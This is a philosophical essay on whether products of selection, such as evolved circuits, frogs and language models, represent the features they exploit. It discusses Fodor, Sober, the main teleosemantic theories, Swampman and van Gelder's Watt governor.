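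In a passage of their book that Sober quotes, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that we understand the toy because we know its internal structure, whereas Darwinian explanations appeal only to an organism's relations to its surroundings. They argue that we could not learn anything about an organism's internal structure from laws about those relations. Sober replies that the outcome in the toy also depends on a relation, between the size of a ball and the size of a hole, and not just on the balls' own properties. The success of organisms similarly depends on how they are related to their environments.

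His reply seems right, and a single death is enough to show it. In *It Got Eaten*, a review of the book, Godfrey-Smith imagines animals whose outer color always goes with a particular color of some internal part that no other animal ever sees. A predator spots one of them against its background and eats it. The outer color, not the inner one, led to the death, as we can work out from what each color does in the animal's life. The same can be true of a thousand deaths, and then there is selection against the outer color. The predator's eyes, the light and the background play the same role as the holes in the toy, although nature's structure is harder to inspect.

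Godfrey-Smith also argues that we first find out what the traits do, and that a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances summarizes what we found. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini write as if we had to settle that claim before we could say what caused what.

The claim that there are no suitable laws is more contested. Fodor makes it mainly because whether a trait helps depends heavily on context. Sober points out that the gravitational force on the earth also depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. His example of a suitable law comes from the geneticist R. A. Fisher. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 80 males and 20 females produce 200 offspring, a male has 2.5 on average and a female has 10. A parent that produces only daughters can then expect four times as many grandchildren as one that produces the same number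 of sons. So when males are in the majority, there is selection for producing daughters, provided that mating is random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that the law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. As an example of how many entries that would take, they mention hearing that more than ten thousand species share Central Park. But Fisher's result needs no separate entries for kinds of creature, because it applies to any species that meets its conditions. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that such mathematical models do not reveal causal mechanisms. Sober agrees that Fisher's result is a piece of mathematics, but for this argument it only has to hold in situations that never arose, and it does.

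The dispute about laws matters less for evolved circuits. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that the laws of physics apply to everything, and deny only that there are laws of evolution in biological terms. The physics of transistors and electromagnetic fields determines whether a circuit would still work without radio waves, even if biology has no laws of its own.

### Two complaints about the definition and the toy

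Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argue that Sober's definition makes Darwinian explanations empty. If "there was selection for T" just means that T caused success, then saying that there was selection for T because T caused success is like saying that John is unmarried because he is a bachelor. They are right about that sentence, but biologists mostly want to explain why a trait is common now. The explanation "T is common now because it helped earlier generations to reproduce, and their offspring inherited it" is not empty, because it could be false. For instance, T might have spread by chance or along with some other trait.

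Their other complaint is that the toy does not say what it is sorting for. A cook who sifts flour wants what falls through the sieve, while a prospector panning for gold wants what stays behind, so whether a device selects for small things or for large ones depends on its user. Sober agrees that somebody has to stipulate whether reaching the bottom counts as winning. But there is selection for size on either stipulation, and for color on neither. In nature, he adds, nobody needs to stipulate anything, because only survival and reproduction count. (In a genetic algorithm the engineer does it, by writing the fitness function.)

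The toy leaves out reproduction. Luque's *From Toys to Games* (2016) describes ten birds that arrive on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests food twice as fast as the others, so it has more time to breed. All the birds leave offspring and none dies young, so no bird is filtered out, yet the fast digesters' descendants make up a growing share of the population. Luque prefers a computer game in which each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones.

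He is right that selection need not eliminate anything. His description of the game as selection for blue is less convincing, because a ball's descendants multiply due to its copying rate, and its color only marks which rate it has. The program assigns the higher rate to the blue balls but could have assigned it to the red ones. By Sober's definition, this is selection of blue balls and selection for fast copying.

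### Radio waves or warmth?

Sober distinguishes a heart's pumping from its thumping by separating the two. We can ask how animals would fare if their hearts were muffled but still pumped, or made the noise without pumping. Geneticists do something similar with two genes that always occur together, knocking out one, then the other, then both.

The same method works for features of the surroundings. Suppose a genetic algorithm scores circuits on a bench next to one PC, which stays on throughout the run. The PC gives off a 25 kHz radio signal and warms the bench by a few degrees. The task is to produce a 25 kHz output, and the winning circuit scores 90 out of 100. The circuit might be picking up and amplifying the PC's signal. It might instead be an oscillator that runs only on a warm bench, since transistors conduct more readily when warm. It might need both the signal and the warmth, or work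 with either.

An experimenter can separate the PC's warmth from its radio waves by putting an earthed metal mesh around the PC, which lets warm air out but blocks most of the waves. She checks with a thermometer that the bench is as warm as before, restarts the circuit and scores it again. She can then test the circuit with the waves but not the warmth by removing the mesh and cooling the bench with a fan. She can remove both by switching the PC off and letting the bench cool. The table gives invented scores for four circuits that would have done equally well during the run.

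| Conditions | Uses the waves | Uses the warmth | Needs both | Can use either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves and warmth | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Warmth only | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Waves only | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the score drops to 10 when the mesh goes on, the circuit exploits the waves. The mesh might have disturbed something else, so she should also put a transmitter inside it that reproduces the PC's signal and see whether the score recovers. She still needs to cool the bench to find out whether the circuit also depends on the warmth. If the score stays at 90 behind the mesh, the circuit may be using the warmth, or it may be able to use either feature. If it can use either, taking away one at a time would make both look irrelevant, and only the bottom row would show that the circuit needs at least one of them.

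The waves and the warmth always occurred together during the run, but there is still a fact about which of them the winning circuit exploited. That fact does not depend on the experimenter who discovers it, because the circuit would have failed behind a mesh even if nobody had thought of building one.

The genetic algorithm, however, used only the scores in the top row, where every circuit scores 90. If one circuit that used the waves and another that used the warmth had both appeared, their scores would have been equal, and chance would have decided which one took over the population. Part of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's complaint is therefore correct. The winning circuit depends on a particular feature, but the search did not favor circuits that depend on that feature over circuits that depend on the other. They are wrong to think that this is a problem for the theory of natural selection,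 which requires only that a trait did cause success. As Godfrey-Smith puts it, there is "nothing extra that selection might achieve or fail to do". But crediting the process with knowledge does require something extra, because knowing about the waves would at least involve treating them differently from the warmth.

### Letting the conditions vary

Fodor says natural selection cannot apply the "method of differences", which means testing possible causes by removing one while keeping the other. Selection cannot plan such a test, but it does not always need to. Suppose the mesh is on the PC in half of the trials. A circuit that uses the waves now averages 50, while one that uses the warmth still averages 90, so the search keeps the second. Nature sometimes separates features in the same way. Two genes close together on a chromosome usually pass to the offspring together, but chromosomes sometimes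 exchange pieces, which can separate the genes. An animal can then have the useful gene without its neighbor.

In this sense a selection process can distinguish two features without a mind, because its results depend on which one a circuit uses. But the toy distinguishes size from color in the same sense, and nobody supposes that it knows anything about size. Once the mesh is on, the search receives scores of 50 and 90 instead of two 90s. It has no record of the mesh or of the waves' role in the lower score, and a flickering power supply could have produced the same scores.

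### How finely causes can divide features

Some features are harder to separate than waves and warmth. Fodor asked in the London Review of Books whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. In a letter, the philosopher Tim Lewens suggested dyeing some bears green and seeing how they do. If they do no worse, their whiteness probably never mattered, and white fur may have spread because it was also warm. But a green bear on snow is neither white nor well matched, so if it does worse, the experiment doesn't show which of the two features was selected for. Lewens did not think this mattered, since bears on snow match their surroundings by being white. Another philosopher, Simon Blackburn, answered Fodor's question by pointing to mountain hares, which change color with the seasons. This suggests that matching helps, and that whiteness helps only where there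 is snow.

The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher decline to say whether the bears were selected for being white or for being camouflaged. They argue that both features contributed to the bears' success, and that nobody has to choose between them. They point out that even if all the pale bears had happened to be born on a Thursday, biologists could still say that being born on a Thursday did nothing for the bears. Fodor replied, correctly, that the two explanations make different predictions about what would have happened in an orange landscape. But an orange landscape is another way to separate the features, so it supports Sober's case as much as Fodor's.

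Some descriptions of a feature cannot come apart in any landscape or laboratory. The signal on the bench goes through 25,000 cycles a second, which is the same as one cycle every 40 microseconds. No experiment could show that the circuit exploits the first and not the second, because there is only one feature there, described in two ways. A person can know that the signal has 25,000 cycles a second without having worked out how long each cycle lasts. Facts about causes do not divide things as finely as that, so they cannot show that a process, or its product, knows a feature under one description and not another. (Theories that derive what a state represents from what it was selected to do have to deal with this as well.)

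### Dennett's reasons without a reasoner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps us predict or explain what it does, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer, for instance, asks which move would be sensible for it rather than which transistors will switch. Dennett also applies the stance to natural selection, and this way of talking seems to give selection some of the understanding it lacks. The biologist asks what a trait is good for, as if "Mother Nature" had chosen it for a reason.

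A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The chick then gets all the food, which is a good reason to do it, but the chick need not understand that reason, and no designer ever thought of it. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. The circuits that became radios could have one too. Using the printed tracks as an aerial made sense because there was a signal to pick up.

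Fodor objects that Mother Nature does not exist, and that fictions cannot select anything. He argues that a metaphor is acceptable in science only if someone can replace it with a literal statement when pressed, and that Dennett cannot do this. Explaining the metaphor in terms of biological function would not help, he says in the London Review of Books, because function is itself one of the notions that need explaining. In *Against Darwinism* he argues that we have no more reason to invent Mother Nature than to explain falling objects by inventing a "Granny Gravity" who prefers them to accelerate at 32 feet per second squared.

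The comparison with gravity leaves out the way a behavior's benefits can make it more common. When a cuckoo gets more food by emptying the nest, more cuckoos in the next generation empty nests, so the benefit helps explain why cuckoos still do it. An apple's fall has no effect on whether later apples fall. Biologists therefore have a use for the question "what is it good for?" that physicists don't have. Sober also gives a literal replacement for the metaphor that Mother Nature had a reason for a trait, which is that the trait had a certain effect and spread because of it.

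With that replacement, though, the reasons add nothing to the causes. If the experimenter's mesh leaves open two explanations of a circuit's success, it also leaves open which one matches Mother Nature's reasons, because we can learn about those reasons only from the causes.

Fodor makes another objection in a footnote, almost as a joke. Intentions sometimes fail, so he asks whether Mother Nature could intend to select for one trait and fail, and whether that would depress her. This matters for the question of knowledge because, on Dennett's way of talking, whatever actually made a trait succeed counts as the reason for it, so Mother Nature can never have been mistaken about what would work. Suppose that an engineer explains the aerial by the PC's radio waves, and the mesh then shows that the circuit only ever needed the warmth. The engineer would have to replace her reason, but neither the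 genetic algorithm nor the circuit would have anything to correct.

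## What would make a state of the product a representation

A circuit can be wrong about something only if one of its states represents that thing. The obvious candidate in Thompson's tone discriminator is its output, which is 5 volts for the 10 kHz tone and 0 volts for the 1 kHz tone. But correlation isn't enough for representation, since puddles correlate quite reliably with rain and nobody thinks a puddle could be wrong about the weather. Several further conditions have been proposed, and many philosophers base theirs on the history of selection.

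### Why correlation is not enough

If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never misrepresent anything, because the cause of any mistake becomes part of what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this account of representation the crude causal theory and tests it on Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. Cats usually cause that belief, but a small fox has now caused it too, so on this theory the belief represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right.

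The theory gives the same result for a circuit. When Thompson heated his chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dipped to 0 volts. If 0 volts stands for whatever produces it, then it stands for "a 1 kHz tone, or a 10 kHz tone on a hot chip", so the dips are correct.

Even a perfect correlation with a feature would not make a state of the product a representation of it. The philosopher Fred Dretske says that a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given certain background conditions, has a probability of one whenever the state occurs. If only people ring the doorbells in a neighborhood, a ringing bell indicates that somebody is at the door. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them. A ringing bell then no longer indicates a visitor, but it doesn't indicate one falsely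 either, because a state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold.

Correlation also has no direction. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. If the two tones are equally common, an observer who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about which is playing, as with a coin toss. If the output always differs between the tones, seeing it removes that uncertainty, so the output carries one bit about the tone. But the tone also carries one bit about the output, and nobody supposes that the tone represents the output. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, points out in the blog post *Teleosemantics!* that a map and its territory carry the same amount of information about each other, although only the map is about the territory.

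According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, or on the function of the system that uses it. On the usual view, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that caused selection to favor them. A thing can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland may secrete no melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why we call the gland damaged. Similarly, a state whose function is to occur when there is a cat can occur when there is only a fox, and that would be a mistake.

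Several of these theories allow functions to come from learning as well as natural selection, so there is a good case for including genetic algorithms. The philosopher Justin Garson would also count processes that keep some items and lose others without copying any. On his view, even the iron threads of Pask's ear could have functions.

### Four accounts of what is missing

On Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Roughly, selection or learning must have given the state its role in controlling behavior because of what it indicated. Dretske himself noticed a difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them toward magnetic north and therefore down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead them up to their deaths, the bacteria seem to have made a mistake. But if the tiny magnets' function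 is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets performed it perfectly. Selection favored both indicating the mud and indicating the field, because the magnets indicate the mud by indicating the field.

In 1986 Dretske responded that a creature can represent something definite only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. If it can, there is no complete list of nearby signs that its state could stand for instead. The philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete once the creature dies. The requirement also seems to rule out mistakes by senses that work without learning, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

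Ruth Millikan pays more attention to the consumer, the part of a system that uses the state. A beaver slaps the water with its tail and the beavers nearby dive for cover. Diving helps these consumers only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger. It could do so even if most splashes were false alarms, provided that diving had helped often enough to explain why beavers still do it. David Papineau, who has a related theory, gives another example in *Teleosemantics*. Monkeys run into trees at one alarm call, look up at a second and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response suits the corresponding danger.

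The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, if selection or learning has shaped them to work together. Millikan adds that a representation must belong to a set of states that match the world according to a rule. For example, the direction and length of the run in a honeybee's dance must vary with the direction and distance of the nectar for the bees that follow the dance to find food.

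Karen Neander pays more attention to how the state comes about. On her account, if selection favored a visual system because it goes into a certain state in response to red, that state represents red. The system must have been causally sensitive to red, because selection cannot favor a sensitivity that nothing had. Neander can also exclude the light that travels from a red object to the eye from what the state represents, because the system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way around.

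Nicholas Shea's account has three conditions:

- The system produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilized that outcome. (Shea also allows a designer's purpose to do this job.)
- The system produces the outcome by means of internal parts that correlate with features of the world, or whose relations to one another match relations in the world.

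A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition. If it also closes them when the light changes, it just about passes. Unlike Millikan, Shea does not require a system to divide neatly into producers and consumers.

### What a frog's state represents

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) breaks a simplified version of this into steps. A dark speck crosses the frog's view and casts an image on its retina. The frog's nervous system goes into a state, X, that depends on the position and speed of the image. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue, and the frog swallows the speck. The speck turns out to be an insect, which nourishes the frog and helps it survive and breed.

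Now an airgun pellet flies past, X occurs and the frog snaps. Whether X is mistaken depends on whether it represents food or just anything small, dark and moving. Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of does not settle which it represents, because both features helped ancestral frogs to succeed, since an insect's appearance triggered the tongue and its nutrients fed the frog. The experimenter's method of separating the two features would show only that the frog needs both.

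On Millikan's account X represents food, because snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. X is therefore mistaken about the pellet. On Neander's account X represents something small, dark and moving, because nothing in the frog's visual system responds to nutrients. X is then not mistaken about the pellet, but it can still be mistaken in other cases, as when a frog with certain kinds of brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Dretske's basic idea leaves open which of the two contents X has, for the same reason that it leaves open the choice between the mud and the magnetic field. Shea's account determines content in a similar way to Millikan's, so X probably represents food on his account too.

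The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. A mutation gives the kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at red things. The mutation spreads because it keeps them out of the valley, where predators called snorf hunt at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would willingly run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. She thinks a state can represent something other than what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could not represent its food as nourishing.

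On her view, then, a system can represent a feature that none of its parts can detect, as long as the feature accompanies something they can detect. Her theory therefore allows products of selection to represent more features than Neander's does.

Bergman argues that we need not choose between saying that the frog's state represents a speck and saying that it represents an insect. He reduces teleosemantics to a core that both Millikan and Neander could largely accept. On this view, a state represents correctly when it is related to the world as similar states were when they led to success. That relation can hold in some respects and not in others. A fly resembles the ancestral cases in being both a speck and an insect, while a pellet resembles them only in being a speck. So when the frog sees a pellet, its state is right in one respect and wrong in another. This seems more reasonable for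 frogs than for people, who can think about specks and insects separately. The view still limits what a state can represent, so X can't represent that it is raining in Paris, because it has nothing to do with the weather there.

### The tone, the chip and the radio signal

The table applies the four accounts to three features that Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio exploited.

| Account | Tone | Stray electrical effects in the chip | Radio signal from the PCs |
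|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Yes | No | No |
| Millikan | Yes, if some part of the circuit uses a state that goes with the tone | No | No |
| Neander | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shea | Doubtful | No | Probably not |

The circuit's output does not represent the stray effects on any account, because those effects stayed the same during selection. Stray capacitance, for example, is one suggested source of the circuit's timing. In Dretske's strict sense, the output does indicate the capacitance, since a condition that always holds also holds whenever the output is at 0 volts. But the output of every other circuit on that part of the chip indicated it equally well, including the steady 5 volts of the best starting circuit, so this can't be why selection kept one circuit and not another. The output also carried 0 bits about the capacitance, because there was no uncertainty about it to reduce.

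A frog needs oxygen and gravity as well as food, and critics have asked why its state doesn't represent those too. Millikan's theory can exclude them because what a state represents must normally vary with the state, and oxygen and gravity are present whether or not the state occurs. The chip's capacitance was likewise the same for both tones. On Neander's account, a state of the circuit could represent the capacitance only if the circuit succeeded because it responded to the capacitance. The circuit's poorer score on another part of the chip suggests that it is sensitive to such properties, but selection could not favor a response to changes in capacitance, because the capacitance never changed.

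For Shea, an internal part could represent the capacitance by correlating with it, but that is impossible if the capacitance never varies. He also allows representation by structural match, but no part of the circuit uses the wiring as a guide to the silicon, even if the wiring matches the pattern of stray effects across the chip. The circuit's mistakes on the new part of the chip were about the tone, and it had no state that could have been wrong about the capacitance.

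The tone is a much better candidate for what the circuit represents. Thompson's score was high only if the output differed between the tones, so selection favored circuits because their outputs indicated which tone was playing, which is close to Dretske's requirement. If we are willing to call the circuit a sensory system, it also meets Neander's main condition, because the circuits succeeded by responding to one tone with 5 volts and to the other with 0 volts. On both accounts, the dips on the hot chip misrepresent the tone.

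Millikan's account requires a consumer. The scoring equipment is a poor candidate because it did its job equally well whether it gave a low score or a high one, so its success did not depend on the output matching the tone. Cells inside the circuit are better candidates, since some may use the voltages of others to keep the output steady, and they evolved together, as Millikan requires. The cells with no wire to the output might be involved, but clamping them showed only that some of them matter, not whether their voltages vary with the tone. If someone connected the output to a robot's wheels and evolved the two together to approach only the low tone, the wheels would be a clear consumer.

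The circuit may not meet Shea's first condition. It worked with tones in any order and over a range of about 10 °C, but it responded to only one kind of input, like the plant that responds only to temperature. If each frequency counted as a different kind of input, the circuit would meet the condition, but then each change in temperature could count as one too, and the plant would also meet it.

Even on the accounts that the circuit satisfies, it is unclear exactly what 0 volts represents. During selection, 0 volts corresponded to the 1 kHz tone, which was also the lower of the two tones and the only one that was not 10 kHz. All three descriptions fit every case in the run, but they do not all apply to a 3 kHz tone, for which the finished circuit's output switched between the two voltages. Bergman, following Manolo Martínez, describes the same problem using the example of a speck that moves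 too fast for any frog to catch. In both examples, past successes fit several rules that differ on the new case.

The two voltages also changed meaning during the run, because the outputs for the two tones swapped. Some theories of function count only recent selection. On those theories, a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, and 5 volts in the final circuit represents the 10 kHz tone, whatever it represented in the circuit's ancestors.

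The accounts disagree about whether the circuit's output represented the radio signal. The output rose and fell with the signal, and selection favored the circuit because the signal drove its output. This fits Neander's main condition, so at each moment the output could represent the strength of the signal. But the score rewarded steady oscillation near 25 kHz, whatever its source. The output was useful because it oscillated, and anything it indicated about the PCs was a side effect, so it fails Dretske's test. It also fails Millikan's, since nothing downstream depended on a match between the output and the signal. Ten of Layzell's other runs produced good oscillators that had no signal to match.

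Shea's account probably also excludes the signal, because the circuit could succeed only by amplifying one kind of source. But suppose Layzell had connected the radio to a fan that cooled the PCs and rewarded circuits that ran the fan only while the PCs were on. Cooling the PCs at the right times would then depend on a state of the circuit matching whether the PCs were on, and Dretske and Millikan would have much less reason to exclude that state.

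### Whether a receptor does any representing

The philosopher William Ramsey objects that a state of this sort may be a mere receptor, which a certain condition reliably triggers and which triggers something else in turn. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat is an example. Even if someone chose the strip because its curl varies with temperature, it works only as a switch. The metals, the heat and the contact explain everything that happens, so calling the curl a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

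Tyler Burge similarly argues that standard teleosemantics is too liberal about which systems have representations. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) illustrate a related objection with the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that simple minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" things. On Hutto and Myin's view, selection can explain why a frog's state is directed at flies, but not why it should count as true or false.

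One reply is that the physical steps explain why the frog's tongue moved but not why moving it worked. The steps up to the snap are the same for a fly and a pellet. To explain why frogs with this mechanism did well, we have to mention that X usually occurred when there was food. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that teleosemantics does not count every state that varies with the environment as a representation, since the state also needs the right history and the right downstream use. This answers the objection that every receptor would qualify, but it doesn't fully answer Ramsey, who could agree that the correlation explains the frog's success and still ask why we should call it representation. *The Presupposition Problem* also argues that teleosemantics takes organized downstream use for granted, so it cannot explain how a system came to have representations.

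A second reply is to look for states that do more than a switch. The input to Thompson's circuit is sometimes high and sometimes low for either tone, so its voltage at any one moment is not enough to tell which tone is playing. The circuit could not hold its output steady just by passing that voltage on. It must keep a trace of how fast the input has been changing, and its output must depend on that trace. The trace stands in for something missing from the present input, which is one of the main things we want representations to do. The radio needs no such trace, because it can amplify the signal as it arrives. Ramsey's description therefore fits the radio better than the tone discriminator, although nobody has found the trace or shown how the circuit uses it.

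### "Optimized to accurately reflect"

Demski summarizes teleosemantics as the view that a symbol means what it has been "optimized to accurately reflect". He wanted to explain meaning without appealing to a reader. If a map means something only because somebody reads it, the meaning of the reader's thoughts needs explaining too, and so on without end. On his view, the process that made the map can give it meaning. That process also determines which of the two represents the other, which mutual information can't do because it is symmetric. The mapmaker changes the map to fit the territory and leaves the territory alone.

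This formula works well for the tone discriminator. The search kept changing the circuits until their outputs fitted Thompson's tones, which stayed the same. By the same formula, the circuit does not represent the stray capacitance, because selection optimized the circuit to work with the capacitance but did not optimize any state of the circuit to reflect it. The radio's output is not a representation either, because the search optimized it to oscillate.

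Lies are a problem for the formula. Someone who lies that the sun is green today has not chosen the words to match the sun, but the words still mean that the sun is green. Demski answers that a whole community works to keep its words accurate, for example by correcting people who misuse them. That is plausible for language, but an evolved circuit has no such community, so only its own history can give its states a meaning.

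### Swampman

If meaning depends on history, two things can be physically identical and differ in what their states represent. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of him. Davidson's friends cannot tell the copy, called Swampman, from the original. But neither evolution nor learning produced Swampman, so on standard teleosemantic theories his parts have no functions and he has no beliefs. Many people find this hard to accept.

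A circuit can have a swamp twin too. Someone could toss a coin 1,800 times, write heads as 1 and tails as 0, load the string onto Thompson's chip, and happen to get his final circuit. The chance of this is about one in 10^542. The coin-toss circuit would distinguish the tones just as well as the evolved one. On the historical theories, though, 0 volts would represent the low tone in the evolved circuit and nothing in its twin.

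In one defence of these theories, Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel. He thinks we would be wrong to call the gauge broken, because nothing ever gave it the job of measuring fuel. If so, we may also be wrong to attribute thoughts to Swampman. This reply is more convincing for the coin-toss circuit than for Swampman, because we have no reason to suspect that a circuit has experiences. Someone who thinks that Swampman would see red when he looks at a rose will find it hard to deny that it seems to Swampman that something is red.

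Millikan and Neander compare representation with water. Water turned out to be H₂O, so people who thought that something else could be water were wrong. If representation turns out to be a matter of history, people who think that Swampman could represent anything are wrong too. Papineau says instead that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if an imaginary being could have it in some other way. Peter Schulte objects that a theory of what representation consists in cannot allow even merely possible exceptions.

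Other theories give history a smaller role. Bence Nanay ties function to what would contribute to an organism's fitness, so Swampman's organs have functions from the start. Shea lets contributions to a system's own survival establish functions, so Swampman's states could acquire them once they had helped keep him alive. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory partly because it relies less on evolution.

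In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes things that some process has optimized from things whose structure looks optimized. Swampman's thoughts are optimized only in the second sense, at least until his brain starts to correct them. If structure is enough, Swampman's thoughts mean something, but so do gas molecules that happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant. If history is required, the molecules mean nothing, and Swampman's thoughts also mean nothing at first. Demski thinks we can choose either. A commenter suggests that structure could be enough if it includes a producer and a consumer with the right roles, which Swampman has and the gas does not.

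The commenter's suggestion would also give the coin-toss circuit representations if the evolved circuit has any, which seems right if we are interested in what the circuit can do now. But it leaves open what counts as a mistake by the coin-toss circuit. On the hot chip, the output of both circuits dips during the 10 kHz tone. We can call the evolved circuit's dip an error because selection kept its ancestors for separating the tones. The coin-toss circuit has no such history, so we need some other reason to treat its behavior on the cool chip as correct.

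### Language models and their selection history

The same question arises about large language models. Teleosemantics can treat their training as a kind of selection because the theory allows functions that come from learning. Pre-training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the model on further examples, often using people's judgments of its answers.

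*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this history does not support the common claim that such models represent the world. It concludes that a pre-trained model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states toward human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgments of the model's outputs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues similarly that a language model's connection to the world derives from human raters. He adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to feed and flee, and that it explains much less about systems selected for producing adequate language.

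*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, reaches the opposite conclusion about at least some models. They argue that to represent something in the world, a state must carry information about it, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and selection must have favored the state for carrying that information. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a position in between, arguing that a match between a model's internal states and the world is not enough for representation, but that models trained only on text might still represent the world.

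This resembles the dispute about the frog, with text in place of the speck and the world in place of the insect. If most documents about a river give the wrong length, a model that predicts the wrong figure will score better in pre-training than one that predicts the true length. Selection therefore favors following the text when the text is wrong about the world, which supports the ICML paper. Millikan's reason for saying that the frog represents food does not carry over easily, because snapping at a pellet doesn't feed a frog, whereas repeating a common error does improve a model's predictions. The argument that selection favors following the text is weaker for training that checks answers against something other than opinion. If the score depended on whether a program the model wrote ran, the program's behavior would be part of the selection history.

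The ICML paper also argues that, at least for understanding, a system can be competent in ways that matter to the world without being directed at the world. A model could then answer questions about rivers well because its states follow people's beliefs about rivers, which are mostly true. In that case, its good answers would not show that it represents rivers, just as the tone discriminator's near-perfect score does not show that it represents the chip.

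## When success requires an internal model

If a task requires a model of the world, a system's success at it shows that the system has one. Several mathematical theorems seem to prove that certain classes of tasks require such a model. If one of these theorems covered everything that selection produces, no organism or circuit could exploit a feature without representing it, and the three claims about knowledge would no longer conflict. But some machines apparently do well with no model at all, and the theorems must be consistent with these cases.

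### Robots without maps

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his view as the claim that all intelligent behavior can emerge from loops between perception and action, without an agent having to learn explicit representations of the world.

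A robot built on this plan might have one loop that turns its wheels away from anything its sonar detects nearby, and another that sends it in a new direction every ten seconds. It could wander around an office for hours without hitting the desks, despite having no map of them. If someone moved a desk, nothing in the robot would go out of date, because the sonar would detect the desk in its new place.

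### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a related case in 1995 with a much older machine. A steam engine's speed changes with its load and steam pressure. James Watt kept the speed nearly steady with a centrifugal governor, a device that windmills already used. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two arms tipped with metal balls hang from it. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and upward. A linkage joins the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms partly close the valve and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

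For light arms of length l that hang from the axis of the spindle, Newton's laws give

angular acceleration of the arms = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g / l) sin θ − friction,

where θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed at which the spindle turns, and g is the strength of gravity. The first term throws the balls outward and the second pulls them back. At a constant speed, the arms settle where the two terms cancel, which is where cos θ = g / (l ω²).

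Van Gelder contrasts Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve and moves it. The computational governor would use numbers to represent the speed and the pressure. Watt's governor has no numbers and no sequence of steps, and van Gelder argues that it has no representations either. He denies that even the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed.

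Van Gelder accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables a system to act appropriately toward it. William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, starts from the same idea but thinks that the angle of the governor's arms qualifies. Van Gelder infers that the notion of representation explains nothing here, because standard explanations of the governor never mention it. Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the word. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a position that the linkage could use. Both agree that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation, but Bechtel argues that the angle represents the speed because the valve uses it as an indicator of the speed.

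Van Gelder then denies that the angle and the speed even correlate, except when the engine runs steadily. In the equation, the speed determines how the arms accelerate, not where they are, so the angle lags behind every change in speed. Bechtel treats the lag as a partial misrepresentation, which any theory of representation has to allow. Van Gelder's last argument, which he considers the deepest, is that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another. But a ship's heading and its compass reading also determine each other when the helmsman steers by the compass, and the reading still stands for the heading.

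Bechtel seems too generous in counting the governor's states as representations only if we require, as Ramsey does for thermostats, that a representation do more than a switch does. He admits that the governor's representations are very low-level, and suspects that van Gelder is really objecting to higher-level ones, such as concepts.

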